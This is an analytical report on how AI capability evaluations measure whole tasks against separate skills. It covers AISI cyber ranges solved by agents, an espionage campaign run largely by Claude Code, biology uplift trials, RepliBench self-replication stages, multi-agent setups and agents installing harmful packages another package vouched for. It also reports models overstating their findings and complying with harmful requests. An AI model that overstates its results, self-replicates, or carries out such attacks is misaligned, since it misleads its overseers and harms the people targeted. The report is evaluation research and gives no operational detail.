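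Zero Energy was meant to last, and AISI took five months to design, build and secure it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had put a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although The Decoder had reported that the model came close to completing The Last Ones.

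Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents, given only the objective, formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It involves both kinds of ability, since running an experiment on an unfamiliar system takes deep technical knowledge and choosing the next one takes planning. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens per attack, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours.

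The result has several limits. AISI had OpenAI's safeguards switched off, and the network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the next version will test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That will separate breaking in from moving around afterwards, a useful step towards testing parts of an attack and the whole attack on the same network. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

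### Ranges with defenders

Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security team. A clumsy attempt in an undefended range only wastes tokens, but defenders watching a network may notice it and stop the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* therefore calls for tests with active defenders.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents both attack and defend simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without a defender, depending on the range, and between 0% and 55% with one. In one military-style exercise, the attacker captured all 16 machines when unopposed and none when a defending agent was present. In a simulated company, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attack to a third of its speed.

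A small model that captured no flags as an attacker on one platform defended there as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In the simulated company, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence, so defence, like attack, can evidently fail because of one missing step.

These results should be read with some caution because several of the researchers work for companies that sell security agents or cyber ranges, and because in one of the three defensive setups the defending agent had full control of every machine from the start, which few real security teams have. Even so, the same attacker went from complete success to complete failure with no change in its abilities, which supports the view that surroundings matter as much as anything in the model. No published test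 has yet run the Astra models against an active defender, so nobody knows how well they would do against one.

### Was it all exploit development?

The jump in spring 2026 may have a simpler explanation than better integration. Perhaps models became much better at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of weaknesses in other software, and could then complete whole attacks because exploit writing had been the bottleneck.

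Epoch AI's review gives this some support. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index, which placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but its advance in finding weaknesses was less certain. Reports of serious weaknesses from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

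The two versions of Mythos Preview fit the explanation well. Epoch AI describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and both models completed 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. The later version, which was much better at exploits, completed 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower. Mythos 5 fits as well, since Anthropic rated it far ahead of Opus 4.8 and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview at skills like exploit development, and its CyScenarioBench scores follow the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, and OpenAI reports that it also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for a browser component.

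*RangeFactory* comes closer to an experiment because it reports results for the same model with and without help. While building the ranges, an agent running on DeepSeek V4-Pro worked from tested instructions and materials for each weakness. It completed the whole attack on 62% of candidate networks, some of which may have been impossible. Without that help, the same model completed 36% of a set of networks that it had already shown to be solvable. The first agent also got feedback and extra tries, so the instructions and materials weren't its only advantage. Still, the results suggest that on short attacks a middling model can combine the steps if someone supplies the exploits.

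But the cyber index doesn't measure only exploit skill. It includes CyScenarioBench and both AISI ranges, and the ranges were among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most. Using the index to explain success on the ranges is therefore partly circular. GLM-5.2's result is also hard to explain by exploit skill, because it matched another model on narrow tests, which cover exploitation, but got less far on the range.

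Exploit development may not be a single skill. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried Mythos Preview, noticed that it could join several minor weaknesses into one serious exploit. A model that gets better at this will score higher on both exploit tests and ranges. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", if it can either write working exploits for many well-protected systems by itself or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general goal. A model can also reach the threshold below it through either exploit development or whole attacks.

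Exploit development was probably a large part of the spring jump. Giving older models ready-made exploits on The Last Ones would provide better evidence, because it would show whether a lack of exploits was what kept them from finishing.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

Anthropic reported the best-known real case in November 2025. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers did not depend on new exploits, and they succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

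The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, and developed little of its own beyond the software that connected those tools to Claude. Any competent hacker could have used each tool years earlier. Claude did the work of combining them, which included reading the results, choosing what to do next and keeping many operations going at once. It worked faster than any human team could, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

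Anthropic published few technical details, so its account is hard for outsiders to verify. If the account is right, the campaign took place more than six months before any model completed The Last Ones. The attackers' model would have scored zero on a test of whether it could finish an attack alone. The attackers didn't need it to, because they could make the hardest decisions themselves and, with 30 targets, could tolerate failing against most of them.

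## Biology, self-replication and AI research: parts and whole tasks

In hacking, models did well on short challenges before they could complete whole attacks, and much of that gap then closed within months. Testers could see this because they can build a network and let a model attack it. Whole tasks are harder to test in other domains. Biological work needs someone in a laboratory, the main test of self-replication covers only its parts, and the best evidence on AI research comes from companies' daily work.

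### Biology on paper

Models have overtaken experts on written tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), experts scored 44% on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, while the best models scored about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included laboratory photographs.

AI also helps beginners with written work. AISI had people without expertise write plans for a virology experiment, some with AI and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this increase would raise a 20% success rate to about 54%.

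One of AISI's agent tests comes closer to a whole task. The agent designs a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, entirely on a computer. By late 2025, agents could find the pieces in online databases even when the instructions were vague. They still struggled to produce a complete design, sometimes because they put the pieces in the wrong order. This looks like an integration gap, but the agents may instead have lacked the biological knowledge to order the pieces correctly. Testing that knowledge separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

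*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices on eight biology benchmarks, two of them agent tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and agent tasks. Each of these 47 typically did only one task, so the study can't compare the same person's results on parts of a task and on the whole task. It also didn't test laboratory work.

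### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied novices working in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

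The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

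The table compares these results with AISI's troubleshooting test.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% (experts) | about 83% (best models alone) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% (novices) | 68.8% (novices) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (novices) | 5.2% (novices) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five of the 76 without AI and four of the 77 with it, which is far too few for a precise comparison. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI access could have cut the rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

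Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

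The AI group did slightly better on most of the other measures. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample (P = 0.059), but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. A model that pooled the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

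Small gains on each task could multiply into a large gain on the whole. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. The trial gives no sign of this, since the same pooled model estimated the gain for the core sequence at 1.3. But the credible interval is 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial can't rule out some multiplication.

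### Where the novices got stuck

In the AI group, 53 people grew cells, compared with 42 in the other group. Only four of the 53 and five of the 42 went on to complete the other two core tasks. AI's help with growing cells therefore did little to improve people's chances of completing the whole sequence, as the O-ring theory predicts when other skills are weak. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had grown cells and the same share had gone on to finish, about six would have completed the sequence instead of four.

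The obvious explanation is that a model can't supply hands-on skill. It can describe how to keep a sample sterile or recognize healthy cells, but a beginner still needs practice to do either. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique.

But hands-on skill doesn't explain all of the results. Researchers had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor at the bench, yet the novices did much better than expected, even without AI. They did much worse than expected at assembling DNA, although it includes a good deal of work that can be done at a computer. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for this task. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right ones about as often.

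AISI's agents failed at similar work when they designed plasmids. Part of the obstacle was therefore a weakness in the models themselves, which high scores on knowledge questions had not revealed. This matters for forecasting because developers can fix a model's errors about DNA much faster than a beginner can develop manual lab skills. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since the trial make significantly fewer such errors.

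The users were another weak point. An expert can often spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a beginner may follow the wrong answer for days. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them. Over the same period, the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

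Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells in the trial. However, AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. These results may not conflict, because the trial's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable benefit. A correlation also would not show that using AI caused the success, since keen participants may both use AI more and work harder.

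The eight-week trial tested parts of the task rather than the whole, because participants never had to join the steps into one project. For example, the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so nobody depended on the DNA they had assembled earlier. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Completing the core sequence meant passing three difficult tests of separate parts, so the result can't show how well people integrate those parts, with or without AI.

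A real project would have more steps that could fail, so a novice would probably be even less likely to finish one in eight weeks. But a determined group could take longer or include someone with training. The models are also old. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the study ended, and today's models are far more capable. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

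### RepliBench and the stages of self-replication

Self-replication means that a model makes working copies of itself on other computers. AISI tests for it with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities a model would need. The evaluations cover four areas: obtaining the model's weights (its trained parameters), obtaining computing power, copying itself there, and keeping the copy running. In one test, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require.

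Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The five best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access afterwards.

AISI has no score for the whole self-replication process. In December 2025, it concluded that models were unlikely to succeed at it in real conditions, because they would have to complete several stages in a row without being noticed, and each stage would be harder than its simplified test. AISI based this judgement on the separate stages, so whether it is right depends on how the stages combine.

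An average success rate of 60% across stages doesn't show how often a model would complete the whole process. Suppose a process has four stages, all necessary and independent of one another. A model that succeeds at each stage 60% of the time completes the process 13% of the time. A model with rates of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30% has the same average but completes it only 7% of the time. These numbers are invented, but AISI's results, like the second model's, are high at some stages and low at others.

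If training improves the second model by ten points on each of its two strong stages, its average rises to 65% and its success on the whole process rises to 9%. If it gains ten points on each weak stage instead, its average is also 65%, but its success on the whole process rises to 13%. Scores on the later stages are therefore a better warning sign than the average.

Multiplying across stages would be wrong if one of them weren't necessary. For example, nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, and a person could provide the computing power. It also leaves out detection, which could stop a model that was good at every stage. A model might also be able to replicate but never try, and AISI had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

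The results for the later stages are probably also out of date. Keeping access to a computer without its owner's help is partly a hacking skill, and AISI recorded these scores before any model had completed one of its cyber ranges. Models that can now take over a hardened network would probably do better at these stages, but it is uncertain how much better, because a cyber range does not require a model to set up a working copy of itself.

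### How much research OpenAI's agents complete

AI research requires choosing a question, writing code, running experiments, noticing when something has gone wrong and deciding what to try next. If AI could do all of this, it could speed up its own development, which is why several companies have a safety threshold for automated research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most existing data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research has been automated. It also proposes tracking other quantities, such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital.

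OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers data from real work. It estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help, with the tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
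| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but the drop is smaller than it would be if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. If it did, squaring the success rates for the shorter tasks would give the rates for the longer ones, about 5% in March and 21% in October. The agents did considerably better in both months.

One explanation is that the agents recover from many of their mistakes. Another is that researchers delegate a long task only if it looks suitable for an agent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. The true improvement could be smaller if researchers have learned which tasks not to delegate, or larger if they now trust the agents with harder ones.

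Success rates differ more by kind of work than by task length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

If a project needed one task of each kind and an agent had to do both alone, it would succeed about 20% of the time by the product rule. Raising the stronger skill, monitoring, from 79% to 95% would increase the project's success rate to only 24%, while raising the weaker one from 25% to 95% would increase it to 75%.

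OpenAI's agents work with human researchers, though, who can step in when an agent fails to write the code. A weak skill then takes up human time but doesn't ruin the project. The researchers can also use the time saved on monitoring to do whatever the agents do badly, as Gans and Goldfarb suggested for ordinary jobs. Uneven skills therefore limit the speed of a team of humans and agents more than its chance of success.

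The agents are evidently useful despite their gaps. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But spending is a poor measure of what the agents achieve, because it also rises when people switch to more expensive models.

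### Google's components and the pace of the whole

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of AI research were being automated, with people still involved, but that the research as a whole had not sped up significantly from end to end. According to Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The 88% figure alone doesn't determine how much faster the work goes, because that also depends on how much human time each change still takes. Suppose every change used to take a person the same time, and AI now makes the other 12% alone and instantly. If people spend as long as before on each of the 88%, the work goes only 1.14 times as fast. If they spend a quarter of that time, it goes about 4.5 times as fast.

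Google's finding of no significant acceleration suggests that the remaining human work, or something else, is still a bottleneck. Computing power may be one, since an experiment that needs thousands of chips for a week still takes a week if an agent writes its code in a minute. If so, better coding agents would do little to speed up research overall until companies eased that bottleneck. The finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because an agent can complete nearly half of the medium-length tasks people give it without changing the overall pace of research much.

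Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) give an example of the human part in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They left an agent to work unattended for 11 hours on speeding up one of Google's software frameworks, which has nearly 800 source files and 17,000 automatic tests. The slowdowns involved several files at once, so the agent had to keep track of how the whole program fitted together.

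The engineers then accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The run cut one preparation step by about 40% in long sessions and made the software load 21% faster. The agent could sustain the work and find real improvements, but people still had to decide which changes to keep. This was a single demonstration by the company that sells the model, so it can't show how often such runs succeed.

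Another possible bottleneck is learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, they showed little sign of improving with practice. A researcher who learned nothing from failed experiments would waste a lot of time, and short tests of separate skills would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Still, a board game is only indirect evidence about research. The Astra models formed hypotheses and designed experiments in AISI's hardest cyber range, but this was within one long attempt, while the board game tests learning across attempts.

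### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, tests whether a model can do a very large programming job from beginning to end. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees while it works. The 25 target programs include tools for cryptography, data compression and bioinformatics.

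According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Another run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

The best score in July 2026 was 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* attributes this score to Opus 4.7 and adds that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

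MirrorCode has no matching tests for the separate parts of its tasks, but short software repairs allow a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, slightly older than the model that rebuilt gotree, solved about 77% of them. If each of gotree's 40 commands were as hard as one such repair, and failures couldn't be corrected, a model with that success rate would rebuild the program less than once in 30,000 attempts. Writing a command may be easier than repairing unfamiliar software, but the model that rebuilt gotree must still have found and corrected many of its own mistakes.

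MirrorCode makes mistakes unusually easy to find. The original program defines the right answer exactly, so the model can compare outputs, find a difference and try again. A beginner in a biology lab whose cells die may not learn why for days, and a researcher may never find out whether a different experiment would have been better. Success on MirrorCode is therefore strong evidence that models can sustain long work when mistakes are easy to see, but weaker evidence about work where mistakes are hard to see.

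Gotree would take a person at least two weeks, yet Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, had a time horizon of only about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Unlike METR's long tasks, gotree can probably be divided to some extent, because it consists of 40 commands, although they share some code. A model can therefore complete it without being reliable on two weeks of work in which every step depends on the last.

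Whether an AI system has completed a whole task also depends on how the task is scored. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one rare case in a minor command. A strict rule would count that as a failure, but Epoch AI treats the program as almost perfectly rebuilt. How much one fault matters depends on what the program is for. A biologist would hardly notice this one, but a similar fault in an exploit could make a whole attack fail.

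Memorisation may have helped, because all the programs are open-source and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did appear to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have raised the scores somewhat.

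## Skills spread over several tools, agents and people

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, ordinary security tools did much of the technical work, Claude connected their results, and people made the most important decisions. When skills are spread out like this, an evaluator has to work out where they are combined before choosing what to test.

The payroll theft described earlier could run in at least four ways:

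| Where the integration happens | How the work runs | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one model | The model gets the goal and chooses every step | The model, with simple tools and a large token budget |
| In software | A program breaks the job into steps and tracks the results | The model together with that program |
| Among several agents | Agents with different jobs pass results to one another | The whole group, compared with its best member |
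| In a person's head | Someone asks a chatbot for each piece and joins the pieces | People of various skill levels using the model |

Incalmo, the software that helped weaker models carry out simulated attacks, is an example of the second arrangement. The last two arrangements are harder to test because nobody releases a finished product that contains all the parts.

### Drexler's services model

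*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that AI could come to do almost everything people do without anyone building a single system that does it all. At the time, most writing on advanced AI described one powerful agent with its own goals.

In Drexler's alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text. Other services assign each part of a job to a suitable service and coordinate the work, and some develop new services when no existing one fits. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with larger but slower tiles underneath to fill the gaps. Together, the services would have the same range as a general AI, but they need not act as a single agent.

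The main argument comes from human organisations. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants and engineers, but they can train separately because their fields overlap little. The manager who coordinates them needs only some of what each one knows. Drexler adds that a similar division of labour can appear inside one AI system. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component learned to send fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and the networks became specialised.

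Drexler did not think this arrangement would be safe by default. Criminals could use the services, and someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed, and testing any one service would be unlikely to reveal this.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) doubts that complex tasks divide neatly among separate services. While writing the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and couldn't see how several services would share that work. Many services would also need the same underlying abilities, so combining them in one system would probably be more efficient. Ngo sees a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent.

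Ngo also objects that the service coordinating the others would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans to handle unfamiliar jobs. If it also had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. The dispute would then be about how well such an arrangement could compete.

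Ngo was largely right about the components. One language model can now translate, write programs and plan, so the typical component is much more general than the services Drexler described. Drexler's account is a better fit for how people use these models, since agents routinely call on separate tools and hand work to sub-agents. Both accounts give evaluators a reason to test the coordinator together with the services it can call on, because it can do little harm without them.

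### Groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI on its own.

In one example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent assigns these jobs and writes the summary.

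Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to adopt such groups to save money, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. They also think that shared standards for communication between agents may matter as much as the agents' own skills. A whole network could then suddenly become more capable if someone introduced a better coordinating program, even if no individual agent improved. People could also be part of the patchwork, for example by doing physical jobs for agents that set the goals and organise the work.

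The financial example is weaker than it looks because its agents differ mainly in their tools. A single modern agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could probably write the report, so the group divides access to tools more than skill. Tomašev and colleagues also relied on evidence that most models had time horizons below three hours. Horizons have grown far longer since then, so fewer tasks need a group.

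Groups could still matter because of their size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every copy they can run today. The difficulty of coordinating agents might then limit a group more than the number of agents would.

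*Institutional AI* (2026) reports that effective groups need shared objectives and members whose contributions complement one another. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest when such a division of roles might appear. Agents that share a codebase or limited computing power get in one another's way if they all do the same thing, so they gain by taking different roles. In the model, crude agents can sustain two roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, but not a whole organisation. The model is theoretical, and measured gains can be small, as they were when Claude Opus 4.6 used sub-agents to find obscure facts online.

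Tomašev and colleagues would look for a patchwork AGI in groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across many kinds of work. Five agents make more attempts and read more text than one, so testers should give the best single agent the same tools, token budget and number of attempts as the group. If the group's advantage then disappears, it came from extra resources rather than integration. Because an open network has no release date on which to run a test, Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring it continuously, for instance for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

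### When every part passes inspection

Measurements of add-on packages for agents show that packages that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Each package contains instructions, often with some code, for a job such as managing a calendar. Developers call these packages "skills", although many of them add access as much as ability. An agent can use every package its owner has installed, so it has their combined permissions.

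*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,520 packages from ClawHub, a public registry. An automatic scanner checked each package for eight permissions, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and for ten forbidden combinations of them. For example, reading files and sending data are each fairly harmless, but together they make it possible to leak private documents. The scanner passed 651 packages. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these packages, 47,075 (22%) had a forbidden combination that neither package had alone.

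Most of these warnings were false alarms. The scanner searches for keywords, so a description that says "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a package uses secret keys. A human reviewer checked 200 warnings, and the results imply that about 18% of all the warnings were genuine (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). If warnings about the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, roughly 4% of all pairs would have a genuine warning. There was only one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two AI models before deciding.

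At a rate of 4%, someone who installs ten of the approved packages at random will have, on average, about two genuinely risky pairs out of 45. However, 57% of the original packages had failed the scan by themselves, and one of those is enough to give an agent a forbidden combination. Many agents can also read files and use the internet before their owners install anything. Checking pairs therefore helps mainly where someone has already restricted both the agent and its packages.

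The 4% figure counts possible combinations, not attacks. To test whether models would act on them, Wang and colleagues made the same harmful request to six models while changing which packages were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no packages, so the risky pair did not make them more willing to comply. Whether an agent uses the abilities its packages give it depends largely on the model. In a separate test of Claude models, Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole harmful sequence in all nine trials, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step in eight trials and refused in the ninth.

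*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* describes experiments in which agents used the packages in a simulated environment. In one test, the first package could only find things, such as a file or a device, and the second could change them. The researchers described an ordinary task without telling the agent to combine the packages harmfully. In another test, they asked the agent to install a harmful package, either directly or after a reviewing package had approved it. The table shows how often the harmful outcome occurred for the five models used in both tests.

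| Model | Second package only | Both packages | Installation, no endorsement | Installation after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 0% | 100% |

The nine models in the first test caused harmful outcomes in an average of 1.4% of cases with the second package alone and 33.6% with both. DeepSeek-V4 had the highest rate with both, at 91.5%. The low rate with one package is partly a result of the design, because an outcome counted as harmful only if the second package acted on something the first could find, so the differences between models are more informative. Opus 4.5 never caused harm when it had both packages, but it installed the harmful package every time another package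 had vouched for it. An evaluator who tested it only with both packages would have badly misjudged its risk when one package vouches for another.

Each test should therefore cover a particular model with a particular set of packages, and the result may not hold if either changes. There are too many sets to test them all. The 651 approved packages form about 46 million groups of three, and Wang and colleagues checked only pairs. They propose checking permissions whenever a user adds a package, which takes less than a thousandth of a second. This check can find risky combinations of permissions, but it can't detect the kind of misplaced trust that misled Opus 4.5.

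A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, so a model that receives only one of them may have no reason to refuse it.

### A person as the joiner

When people use a chatbot, they usually do most of the work of combining skills themselves. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested how far people with limited hacking skills could get this way. The research institute RAND ran the trial for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains on practice systems, and half of them could use leading models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

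AI access made little clear difference to whether people finished the chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started, through basic skills, motivation or both. Refusals hindered half of the participants who had AI.

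The result resembles that of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI did not measurably help novices complete the whole series of biology tasks. But the hacking trial required no physical work, so software could take over the person's part.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process got stuck. RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had been too hard for both novices and technical users in 2025.

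That conclusion is plausible, but RAND did not test it on new novices. The second study also replaced the 2025 models with newer ones and the chatbot with an agent that could act for itself, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the agent taking over the integration from the person. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Testers who want to measure one agent's ability should reset the system between runs, though a real attacker would willingly use changes left by earlier runs.

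People may leave the work of combining skills to an AI even when they don't plan to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages between competitors and an AI assistant. Many teams had intended to work alongside the assistant but began giving it entire tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on their expertise, because experts wrote better and more technically detailed prompts. RAND's simple prompts suggest that expertise may matter less with a stronger agent, at least on practice systems like these.

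A trial that requires people to ask an AI for help one step at a time could underestimate what they would achieve by delegating the whole job. A better trial would give novices and technical users the same current model, with half of each group using it as a chatbot and the other half using it as an agent. Comparing the halves would show how much people gain when they no longer have to join the steps themselves.

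## What tests of separate skills can and cannot show

A company about to release a model rarely has results from an ideal trial. It has to judge whether the model is dangerous from scores on tests of separate skills and perhaps a few results from whole tasks.

### Four results and what follows from each

| Result | What an evaluator can conclude | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a necessary skill | It can't complete the task | Nothing can substitute for the skill |
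| The model has every skill | It could complete the task if it can combine them | The list of skills is complete, and the skills carry over from the tests |
| The model fails the whole task | It can't complete this task under these conditions | The testers drew out its full ability and ran enough attempts |
| The model completes the whole task | It could do the same to a similar real target | The test resembles the target, and the model didn't use a shortcut |

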